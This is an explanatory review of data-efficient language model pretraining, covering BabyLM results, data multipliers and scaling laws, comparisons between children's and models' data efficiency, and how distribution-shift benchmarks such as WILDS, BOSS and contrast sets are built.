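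| Year | Track | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Strict | GPT-BERT, 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024 | Strict-Small | GPT-BERT, 70.4 | 61.6 |
| 2024 | Text and images | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| 2025 | Strict | Simple Diffusion, 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 2025 | Strict-Small | AMLM, 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 2025 | Text and images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| 2025 | Interaction | BLM, 54.4 | 54.1 |

GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. It scored 86.1% on BLiMP, about 2.5 points below the human score. Trained on 10 million words, it also did better than the best 2024 baseline trained on 100 million. The tenfold difference may overstate the saving in data, because the organisers had found the baseline unstable to train and there was not yet a limit on how many passes GPT-BERT could make over its training data.

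Hu and colleagues used a regression to compare the methods in the 2024 entries. Entries with a new training objective scored 4.5 points higher on average, those with a custom dataset 4.8 points higher, and those with a new architecture 3.5 points higher. Curriculum learning, which presents the training text in a deliberate order such as easy to hard, was the most popular approach in both years. The 2024 entries that used it scored 3.6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Entries that built in linguistic knowledge scored 7.3 points lower. These are correlations among 64 models by different teams, so they don't prove that any method caused the difference in scores.

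More computation also went with higher scores in 2024. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in either Strict track, perhaps partly because of the new cap on passes. The baselines that year included GPT-BERT, and no competition entry in Strict beat it. (The organisers ran it in six variants, so the best of them had a slight advantage.)

No entry that used images beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025, even on tests that involve pictures. But only three teams took part in the first year and one in the second, and the image features that the organisers supplied may have held them back, so the results are weak evidence about whether images would help a model learn language.

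In the 2025 interaction track, a larger model could teach the student model. In the winning entry, BLM, the student continued a story and Llama graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then adjusted the student's weights to raise its grades. BLM barely beat the track's baseline, in which Llama corrected the student's writing, and both scored nearly nine points below the best model trained only on 100 million words of text.

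### The 2026 round

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current BabyLM rules. The organisers merged the image and interaction tracks into the two Strict tracks and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words. They adjust the word counts because the same content takes about 5% more bytes in Dutch than in English and 1% fewer in Chinese.

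Entrants in the Strict tracks can now use an approved outside model to write training text or grade their own model's output. Text that the outside model writes counts towards the budget, but the outside model's own training text counts only if the entrant's model learns from the outside model's output probabilities. This weakens the budget as a measure of data efficiency. A story written by Llama reflects choices that Llama learned from trillions of words, so a good score can show how little well-chosen text a model needs without showing how much it could learn from ordinary text.

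For *Qwenfant*, an entry in the multilingual track, Edman and Fraser (2026) had a language model summarise the English BabyLM text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They trained a larger network on the result, with characters rather than word pieces as its input. The network scored 11 points above their baseline and ranked first when they submitted it.

A separate contest for Chinese drew 18 teams. According to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), different models came first in language understanding, cognitive modelling and knowledge of Chinese characters. The choice of test therefore determined which model counted as the most data-efficient.

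### Turning a loss into an amount of data

A BabyLM score doesn't indicate how much text a better method saves. The data multiplier does. It usually starts from a model's loss on text held back from training. Researchers train a baseline on several amounts of text D and fit a curve such as

L(D) = E + A / D^α

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and α determine how high the curve starts and how quickly it falls. They then train a model with the new method on D tokens and solve the equation for D′, the amount of text with which the baseline would reach the same loss:

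D′ = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

The multiplier is D′ / D.

Suppose E = 2, A = 1.2 and α = 0.25, with D in billions of tokens. With 200 million tokens, the baseline has a loss of 2 + 1.2 / 0.2^0.25 = 3.79. A new method trained on the same text has a loss of 3.20. The baseline would need (1.2 / 1.2)⁴ = 1 billion tokens to match it, so the multiplier is 5.

### Unlimited computing and 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Pre-training under infinite compute* to study how far computation can substitute for text. They note that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%. They limited their main experiments to 200 million tokens of web text.

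The obvious ways to use more computation, making more passes over the text and enlarging the network, soon stopped helping. Taken too far, either one made the model overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and did worse on new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues first increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger networks always did better.

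They then trained several networks separately, each with its own random starting weights and order of text, and averaged the predictions of this group, called an ensemble. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each did better than an infinitely large single network was predicted to do. Kim and colleagues suggest that each network learns different useful patterns in the text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Predicted loss with unlimited computing | Predicted multiplier | Multiplier of the best model they trained |
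|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 (measured) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The often-quoted data-efficiency figure of 5.17 is an estimate for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large networks. Kim and colleagues calculated it by fitting three curves, one each for the number of networks, their size and the amount of text. The 3.75 figure is for an ensemble they actually trained, made up of five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, and it requires only the curve for the amount of text.

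Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single small network can provide much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million weights, generate text, then trained one network of that size on the generated and original text together. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

### A scaling law for scarce data

The multiplier is only as good as the fitted curve. Many researchers use the Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from the number of weights N and the number of tokens. With U for the number of *different* tokens, it is

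L = E + A / N^α + B / U^β

Because the law's two fractions are separate, going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained for many passes on 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that larger networks benefited more from extra text. This makes sense because a small network lacks the capacity to use much more text, while a large one has the capacity but too little text.

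Their alternative, SoftQ, puts both quantities inside one power:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The effect of more text now depends on the size of the network, and ρ sets how sharply the main limit switches between the amount of text and the size of the network. Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.006 for SoftQ. SoftQ also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues better.

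An error of 0.031 matters because the effects researchers want to measure can be that small. Xu and colleagues also tested a training method that hides random words in the input while the network still predicts the next word. In their largest network, it lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. SoftQ converts the gains from this method at 200 to 400 million tokens into a multiplier of about 1.3. The other laws gave different multipliers, all higher at 400 million tokens.

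### Slowrun

NanoGPT Slowrun, a benchmark run by the research company Q Labs, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, allows unlimited computation and ranks methods by loss. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, March 2026) reported that an ensemble trained on those tokens performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. The ensemble's networks had 1.8 billion weights each and 18 billion in total.

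By June, the company had raised the multiplier to 12.9. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a cheaper way to build an ensemble:

1. Raise and lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in cycles of two passes over the text, and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle.
2. After the early cycles, train each new copy partly to imitate the predictions of the copy before it.
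3. Use a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each copy's predictions get.

This used 56 passes in total and matched eight separately trained networks that had used 256. The 100 million tokens do not include the held-out text used in the last step, but that text should count towards the budget under the rule that Perez and colleagues proposed for few-shot learning.

### Compared with what?

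Slowrun's tenfold data saving and the fivefold saving of Kim and colleagues are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. Kim and colleagues had already tuned their baseline's size and number of passes over the data, whereas Slowrun's multiplier is relative to nanochat, a standard small model.

A modest improvement to the baseline can substantially lower the multiplier. Suppose that tuning the baseline lowers A from 1.2 to 1.1 in the example with a multiplier of 5. The baseline's loss at 200 million tokens drops only from 3.79 to 3.64, but it now needs just 706 million tokens to match the new method, so the multiplier falls to 3.5.

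A badly tuned baseline also accounted for most of the data-efficiency advantage that several groups had reported for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the ordinary model wasn't necessarily better.

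The largest multiplier that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5, has the same weakness. They took a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The single model used settings from earlier work. With those settings, a model trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 30.6%, and using smaller batches of text raised its average to 34.5%. A better-tuned run on the full 73 billion tokens might therefore have beaten the ensemble.

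### When the loss falls and the scores don't

Validation loss is an i.i.d. measure, because the validation text in these experiments comes from the same source as the training text. A model can lower this loss by learning patterns specific to one web collection, and the multiplier then reflects how much less text the model needed to learn those patterns.

Scores on other tasks are a partial check on gains measured on validation text. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before testing on three question-answering benchmarks. Their best ensemble beat their best model without strong weight decay by 9% on average, so the gain was not confined to the validation text.

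Converting benchmark scores into multipliers works less well. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, Mandal and colleagues' ordinary ensemble scored 67.0% and q0 scored 68.2%. This difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance, yet it raised the multiplier from 8 to 17. The biggest benchmark gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment was from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, but BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%.

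Sometimes a lower loss brings no improvement on other measures. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) first trained small networks on sequences without words, such as piano music, artificial grammars, proteins and cellular automata (rows of cells that change by simple rules), and then on BabyLM's text in three languages. The idea was that a network might learn from music or grammar to expect hierarchy and repetition, and then need less text to learn a language.

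The best networks reached the baseline's final loss after about 60% as many tokens, even counting the music or grammar. This count includes repeated text, so it measures how long training takes as well as how much text it needs. But none of these sequences reliably improved scores on the language benchmarks. Extra English text from Wikipedia lowered the loss by much more and raised scores by a little over one point.

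### From millions of tokens to trillions

All the experiments that trained models from scratch were tiny by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues went up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated savings of about fivefold at every size they tried. Their fitted curves for the different methods had nearly the same E and α. If these are exactly the same, the multiplier is

D′ / D = (A_baseline / A_method)^(1/α)

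which doesn't depend on D, so the saving would persist however much text there was. This is a reasonable guess for somewhat larger corpora, but applying it to a commercial model means extrapolating at least a thousandfold.

At that distance, the fitted curves contradict each other. Kim and colleagues put the loss that would remain with unlimited text at about 1.9. The curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to the same web collection, for infinitely large networks with strong weight decay, is

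L = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125

with U in billions of tokens. At a trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.25, well below what the other curve treats as unattainable. Differences in set-up explain only part of this, since the two curves are about 0.4 apart at 200 million tokens.

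## Are people more data-efficient than language models?

The best methods for pretraining on scarce text reduce the data needed by a factor of perhaps 5 to 13. The gap between language models and people looks far larger, but the claim that people learn from less data mixes three comparisons. The first is between a child learning a first language and a network that starts pretraining with random weights, and here people are clearly ahead. The second is between an adult learning a new skill, such as driving, and a trained model that developers train further, and the evidence for this one is mostly anecdotal. The third is between a person and a model working with an unfamiliar game or document in a single sitting, where the best models have caught up on the few tests available.

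### How many words does a child hear?

The most thorough count covers one boy, the son of an MIT professor. For *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015) recorded sound and video in every room of his home and transcribed the speech from when he was 9 to 24 months old. The transcripts contain about 8 million words, spoken by him or within his hearing. The recordings covered roughly 70% of his waking hours, and the team transcribed nearly 90% of the recordings. If speech was just as frequent in the hours that weren't recorded or transcribed, the full count would be nearly 13 million words, or about 850,000 a month. His vocabulary was about average for his age.

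Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, takes 100,000 words a month as a lower bound on the speech a child hears and a million as a rough upper bound, which gives 6 to 60 million words by age 5. A 20-year-old who hears a lot of speech and reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million, while one who hears little and doesn't read might reach only 30 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) quotes two older estimates for age 5, 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million words, which both fall within Frank's range.

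Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that American children have encountered under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same source to between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. The top of that range isn't credible, because a child would have to encounter about 250 words a minute through every waking hour.

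Families differ widely in how much speech their children hear. In a study of 12 American families, *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates* found that the most talkative parents spoke to their infant 15 times as often as the least talkative. Linzen cites a similar hourly ratio between highly educated American families and the Tsimane. He also cites an old estimate of only 3 million words a year for children in poorer Western families, but income may matter less than this estimate suggests. Bergelson et al. (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, analysed over 40,000 hours of recordings and found that socioeconomic status didn't explain how much adult talk children heard.

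Counts of speech directed at children also leave out the speech that children overhear. Each hour, Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru hear about 4 minutes of speech directed at them and 16 minutes of surrounding speech, according to *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) showed that Tseltal Mayan infants knew greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing.

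### How much text does a model need?

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and developers of some later open models report using up to 40 trillion. Fifteen trillion is 150,000 times the 100 million a child gets. But developers chose to use these amounts, and a model may need much less to match the child.

The size of the gap depends on the ability. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best models from the first BabyLM round came within a few percentage points of people at judging which sentences are grammatical. These models were trained on at most 100 million words, although they could make many passes over that text. But according to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, the same models couldn't produce or understand basic questions, which children can do by age 2.

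A model needs much more text than a child does before it can learn a new task from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning begins at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. That is roughly 40 to 80 times as much language as a five-year-old who is talked to a lot has heard, and a five-year-old can already learn the rules of a new game. The ratio is a rough lower bound, because early in-context learning falls well short of a child's reasoning. But Frank warns that researchers exaggerate the difference by giving children simple tasks with plenty of help and giving models complex ones.

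Datasets with the same number of words can still differ in how much they help a model on a given test. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) points out that a small model may do well on a test simply because its training text happened to contain the test's words and constructions.

### Children speed up

Children also become better at learning words as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children said between the ages of 8 and 36 months. Leaving out differences between children, it amounts to

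odds that a child says a word = c × (age)^κ

where c depends on how hard the word is. If κ = 1, every month of listening adds equally to the odds, so doubling a child's age doubles them. The estimates of κ for five groups of children, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

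Frank then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly each word became predictable as the data grew. The equivalent of κ was about 1, so their learning didn't speed up.

This is good evidence that the two learn differently, but the number for children also reflects improvements in toddlers' memory and in their ability to hear and pronounce words. The networks were too small, and trained on too little text, to develop much in-context learning, which might let a larger model speed up its learning.

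### Can a bigger network close the gap?

In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it can't. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. (With the published figures of 15 to 40 trillion, it is 75,000 to 200,000.)

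An obvious reply is that large networks learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. It has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Patel answers that under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data. The law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

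where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The saving follows in four steps:

1. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of it between N and D in the best way. Then making the network 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.
2. The part of the loss due to limited size is therefore β/α times the part due to limited data.
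3. An infinitely large network has no loss from limited size. It can reach the same total with less data, D′, for which B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β.
4. Solving for the saving gives D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. To match a model trained in the best proportions on 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need 1.8 trillion, almost 9,000 times Patel's estimate for an adult.

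The factor of 8.5 depends on the exponents and on how training is split between network size and data. Developers often train a smaller network on more text than the best split would suggest, because small networks are cheaper to run. If limited size adds three times as much loss as limited data in such a network, the saving from infinite size is 4^(1/0.28), or about 140. Patel writes that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, but the saving is very sensitive to β. If both exponents were 0.15, the factor would be about 100, and if both were 0.1, it would be about 1,000.

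The law also assumes that network size and data contribute separately to the loss and that the network makes only one pass over its text. Neither assumption holds when data is scarce, as it is for a child.

A deeper problem is that the derivation compares networks at equal loss, and people have no comparable loss. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of web text. So no amount of reading would bring a person to a frontier model's loss, and no amount of text in the formula corresponds to a person's other abilities. Patel's calculation is a good reason to doubt that larger models alone would reduce the data today's training methods need to a few hundred million tokens. His further conclusion, that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", needs a test on which both people and models can be scored.

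### What people start with

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay by Samuel Knoche on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people start with priors from evolution, take in far more than words, replay their experiences and have much larger networks. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to work out what future AI might look like, disputed several of these points in the comments.

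Patel had already replied to the point about evolution. The human genome holds at most about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a pretrained network. It could have passed on good training signals, which take up much less space. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that the brain has many specialised signals, each training a part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

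If that is right, people's head start explains why they need less data, but they still need less. Whether a comparison should adjust for the head start depends on its purpose. Chollet's definition of intelligence adjusts for priors, so a learner that starts with more of them is rated lower if it reaches the same skill from the same data. A developer who wants to know how much text a model needs has no reason to make that adjustment.

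Small models can help show which priors a child needs. Wilcox and colleagues argue that if a network with no built-in grammar learns a rule from as many words as a child encounters, then a child could in principle learn the rule without innate knowledge of it. A model trained on trillions of words can't show this, partly because its training text may include linguistics textbooks that state the rule.

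### Do the senses make up the difference?

Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits per token, has received 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as the model. Patel converts sensory input to tokens and gets only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, while Knoche's figure is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens at 4 bits each. Because these estimates are more than a thousandfold apart, counting bits can't settle whether people are more data-efficient than language models.

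Byrnes has a better argument that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain human learning. If it did, losing nearly all of that data should do enormous damage. By his rough estimate, more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed. He adds that a comparison that counts what children see should also count the images that developers train models on.

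*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument, but notes that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and yet do much worse on language tasks. The senses may therefore matter for language in particular. The example of deafblind people is strong evidence against explaining people's data efficiency by the amount of sensory data they receive. But deafblind people still have touch, handle objects and interact with other people, so their example doesn't show that a child could learn a language from words alone.

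### Does replaying an experience count as more data?

People go over past events in their minds, and Knoche suspects that this replay helps the brain learn more from each one. Some game-playing programs do something similar. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond, plans with those predictions and trains again on old moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It scored far below it on some of the others, such as *Private Eye*, where it got about 100 points and the human score was 70,000.

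Byrnes replies with the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from some 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. Also, people take in almost nothing new while replaying a memory, so their replay displaces fresh experience instead of adding to it.

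If data efficiency means needing less experience, then replay is a fair way to achieve it. But Byrnes is right that replay on AlphaZero's scale can't explain people's data efficiency. At one game a minute, 40 million games would take 76 years without sleep. Replay could run faster than real play, but Byrnes doubts it is faster by orders of magnitude.

### Learning to drive, and other new skills

A teenager learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its software. Knoche objects that the teenager has had nearly two decades of "pretraining" in how objects and people move. A car's computer also can run only a small network, which needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance.

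An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which Knoche cites, shows how much such experience helps. People finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and spikes so that players couldn't recognise them, people took more than 20 minutes. On a smaller version of the game, most of these disguises made little difference to a program that learned from scratch.

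Patel answers that even if all 16 years count as practice, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data. Byrnes accepts that comparing hours at the wheel is unfair and proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving. He is confident that no existing program would pass, since that would have been a far easier way to build a self-driving car. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing. But he gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

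For office work, Patel points to the market for training data, where he estimates that developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. He says an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards successful attempts, a model may try one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

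These amounts reflect what developers find worth paying for, rather than the minimum a model could learn from. Patel himself notes that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so they have little reason to economise. Knoche observes that a frontier model can often learn a new notation from one example. A fair test would give educated adults and a pretrained model the same course in the same profession and plot both learning curves, but neither Patel nor Knoche cites such a test. The driving case suggests that people probably learn physical skills from less data than models do, but whether this is also true of office skills is an open question.

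### Learning in one sitting

In direct comparisons of learning within a single sitting, people no longer have a clear lead over language models. On ARC-AGI-3, EBR-bench and the Kalamang translation test, the best models did about as well as the typical human participant or better. Given the doubts about harnesses and practice on similar games, these results don't show that models learn as quickly as people from every kind of unfamiliar material.

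By default, a model also loses what it learned this way when the next session starts with an empty input. It then has to learn the game again unless the harness kept the model's notes, whereas a person will still know most of the game the next day.

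## How are tests of distribution shift built?

A learning curve needs only one test set, but measuring robustness requires a second, whose designers must choose how its items will differ from the training data. That choice can greatly affect the score. One model, fine-tuned on product reviews, scored 93% on film reviews from one dataset and 47% on sentences from another.

### What a designer has to choose

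Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments on generalisation with a taxonomy now known as GenBench. Three of its five headings describe the shift itself: its source, its type, and the stage of training at which it occurs. (The other two are the researchers' motive and the kind of generalisation they want, such as to new topics or new languages.)

The source determines how much control the designer has. Suppose every example in a collection has some property τ, such as its length, author or date. Two rules, f_train and f_test, then pick out the training and test data:

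p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p_test(x, y) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

If τ is length, f_train might accept sentences of up to 20 words and f_test only longer ones.

A designer who uses two existing datasets that already differ controls neither the texts nor the rule that separates training data from test data. Splitting one existing dataset by a property such as sentence length gives control of the rule. In a generated shift, one part of the data is natural and the designer makes the other, usually the test set, as with HANS. Fully generated data comes entirely from templates or a program. More control makes it easier to identify what caused a failure, but harder to estimate how often the failure would occur in text that people write. Almost half of the 619 experiments used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very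 few studies that compared results across different sources of shift.

The vast majority of the experiments tested covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the correct label for each text stays the same. Concept shift, in which the same text has one label in training and another in the test, makes a poor test because it isn't clear which label a good model should give.

The stage matters because designers often know only some of the training data. Designers who fine-tune a model can compare the test items with the fine-tuning set, but those who only prompt it would have to compare them with the pretraining data, which is usually huge and often secret. Many in that position assume the shift without checking it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, explicitly assumes that its two OOD benchmarks are out-of-distribution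 for the models it tests. Hupkes and colleagues call this an assumed shift. They found that a growing share of experiments relied on it, and thought the field was moving in the wrong direction.

Five designs cover most of the tests in use:

| Design | How designers get the test items | Stage at which the shift occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural splits | Take another dataset, or hold out some authors or subjects | Between fine-tuning and test |
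| Minimal edits | Change a few words of existing items so that the answer changes | Between fine-tuning and test |
| Adversarial items | Have people write questions that a current model gets wrong | Between fine-tuning and test |
| Held-out combinations | Generate sentences that combine known parts in new ways | Between training and test |
| Families of variants | Write several versions of one easy task | Between pretraining and test, usually assumed |

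### Splits by source, author or subject

The simplest design uses existing datasets that differ from the training data. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on the training sets of GLUE and tested them on 15 other datasets with the same kinds of label. For example, models trained to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews were tested on customer reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart. The best fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2% on GLUE and 74.6% on the other datasets.

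*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead splits individual datasets into training and test sets. Most of its ten datasets contain images, but one consists of Amazon reviews, and the model must predict each review's star rating from its text. The training and test sets have no reviewers in common. One training review calls a pair of shoes "decent" and complains that the colour fades very quickly, yet its author gave five stars. Another reviewer might well have given three stars with the same words, so changing reviewers also introduces some concept shift.

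The model got 71.9% of test ratings right on average. To see whether it was equally accurate for all users, Koh and colleagues ranked the test users by the model's accuracy on their reviews and reported the accuracy at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8%. Unfamiliar users explain at most part of that gap. If each user had 75 test reviews and the model were equally good on all users, chance alone would put the 10th percentile near 65%. Some users' ratings are probably also harder to predict, however much training data there is.

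Another WILDS dataset tests how well a classifier detects toxicity in comments that mention particular groups, such as Christians or Black people. Accuracy was 92.2% overall and 56.0% on the worst subset, where each subset contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one group. Worst-subset accuracy is a harsher measure than overall accuracy, so the 36-point gap overstates the effect of which group a comment mentions.

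Neither GLUE-X nor WILDS says much about how different its datasets are. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, complained that researchers mostly picked popular datasets, some of which were nearly the same. They built a benchmark called BOSS by a stated procedure, with one training dataset and three OOD test sets for each of five tasks. For sentiment it went as follows:

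1. Collect candidate datasets. There were seven, from shops, film sites, Twitter and a project that collected deliberately difficult sentences.
2. Choose a large and varied one for training. They took Amazon reviews from 29 product categories.
3. Convert every text into a vector with SimCSE, a network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Average the vectors of each dataset and compute the cosine between the averages, multiplied by 100.
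4. Fine-tune a model, T5-large, on the training dataset and test it on all the candidates.
5. Keep at most one dataset per kind of source, and prefer those with low similarity and a large drop in accuracy.

| Test dataset | Similarity to the Amazon reviews | Accuracy of T5-large | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (more of the same) | 100 | 90.9% | Training dataset |
| IMDb film reviews | 37 | 92.7% | No |
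| SST film-review sentences | 34 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval tweets | 25 | 49.9% | Yes |
| DynaSent difficult sentences | 57 | 47.4% | Yes |

IMDb and SST had a similarity of 85, which supports the complaint, since researchers had often trained on one and used the other as the OOD test. But similarity predicted accuracy poorly. IMDb was much less similar to the Amazon reviews than DynaSent was, yet T5 did better on IMDb than on Amazon itself. IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes it easier. Step 5 therefore depends heavily on the drop in accuracy, which can also occur because a dataset's texts are difficult or its labels are unreliable, not only because the dataset is different.

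WILDS has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy fell a lot, and they list several they left out because the drop was too small, including Amazon reviews split by product category or by year. The benchmark is useful for developing more robust methods, but its average gap doesn't estimate how much accuracy falls with a typical change of author or place.

The fine-tuned models in these three benchmarks are old. Without any examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from 2023, scored 74% on DynaSent and 68% on the tweets, far above T5, though it was behind T5 on Amazon reviews. But models fine-tuned on one source still do worse on others. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned classifiers to detect machine-written text. One trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews while wrongly flagging 1% of human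 ones. On MAGE, a collection of ten kinds of text from 27 generators, it caught 3.4% at the same rate of false alarms.

That comparison changes both the subject and the generators. To change only the subject, Shen and colleagues also trained the detector on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth. The detector still did clearly worse than on familiar subjects, but the drop was smaller.

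### Small edits that change the answer

A new dataset differs from the old one in many ways, so some tests edit existing items instead, which keeps nearly everything fixed. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts, mostly the people who had built a dataset, to change a few words of a test item so that the right answer changed too. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. One item pairs the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" with a question about which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the answer and leaves the rest of the sentence, including any artifacts, unchanged.

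The team did this for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand items took one person about a week. On DROP, which asks questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, which was 39% on DROP. The lowest consistency figures are more revealing than average accuracy. In one test, a program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to, as in "they demanded talks with local US commanders" and "they demanded talks with great urgency". It got 46% of the edited sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 17% of the pairs. Since there were two plausible answers, this means it almost always chose the same one regardless of the phrase.

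To check whether the edited items were simply harder, members of the team who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 items from each of four datasets, before and after editing. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The models' scores fell much more on three of the datasets, but on the fourth, a set of arguments for and against various claims, the model lost only 4.6 points and people lost 1.2. DROP wasn't among the four, and some of its edits added steps to the reasoning. The model scored 67.5 on the questions with added steps and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events, so the added steps don't explain most of its fall in score on DROP.

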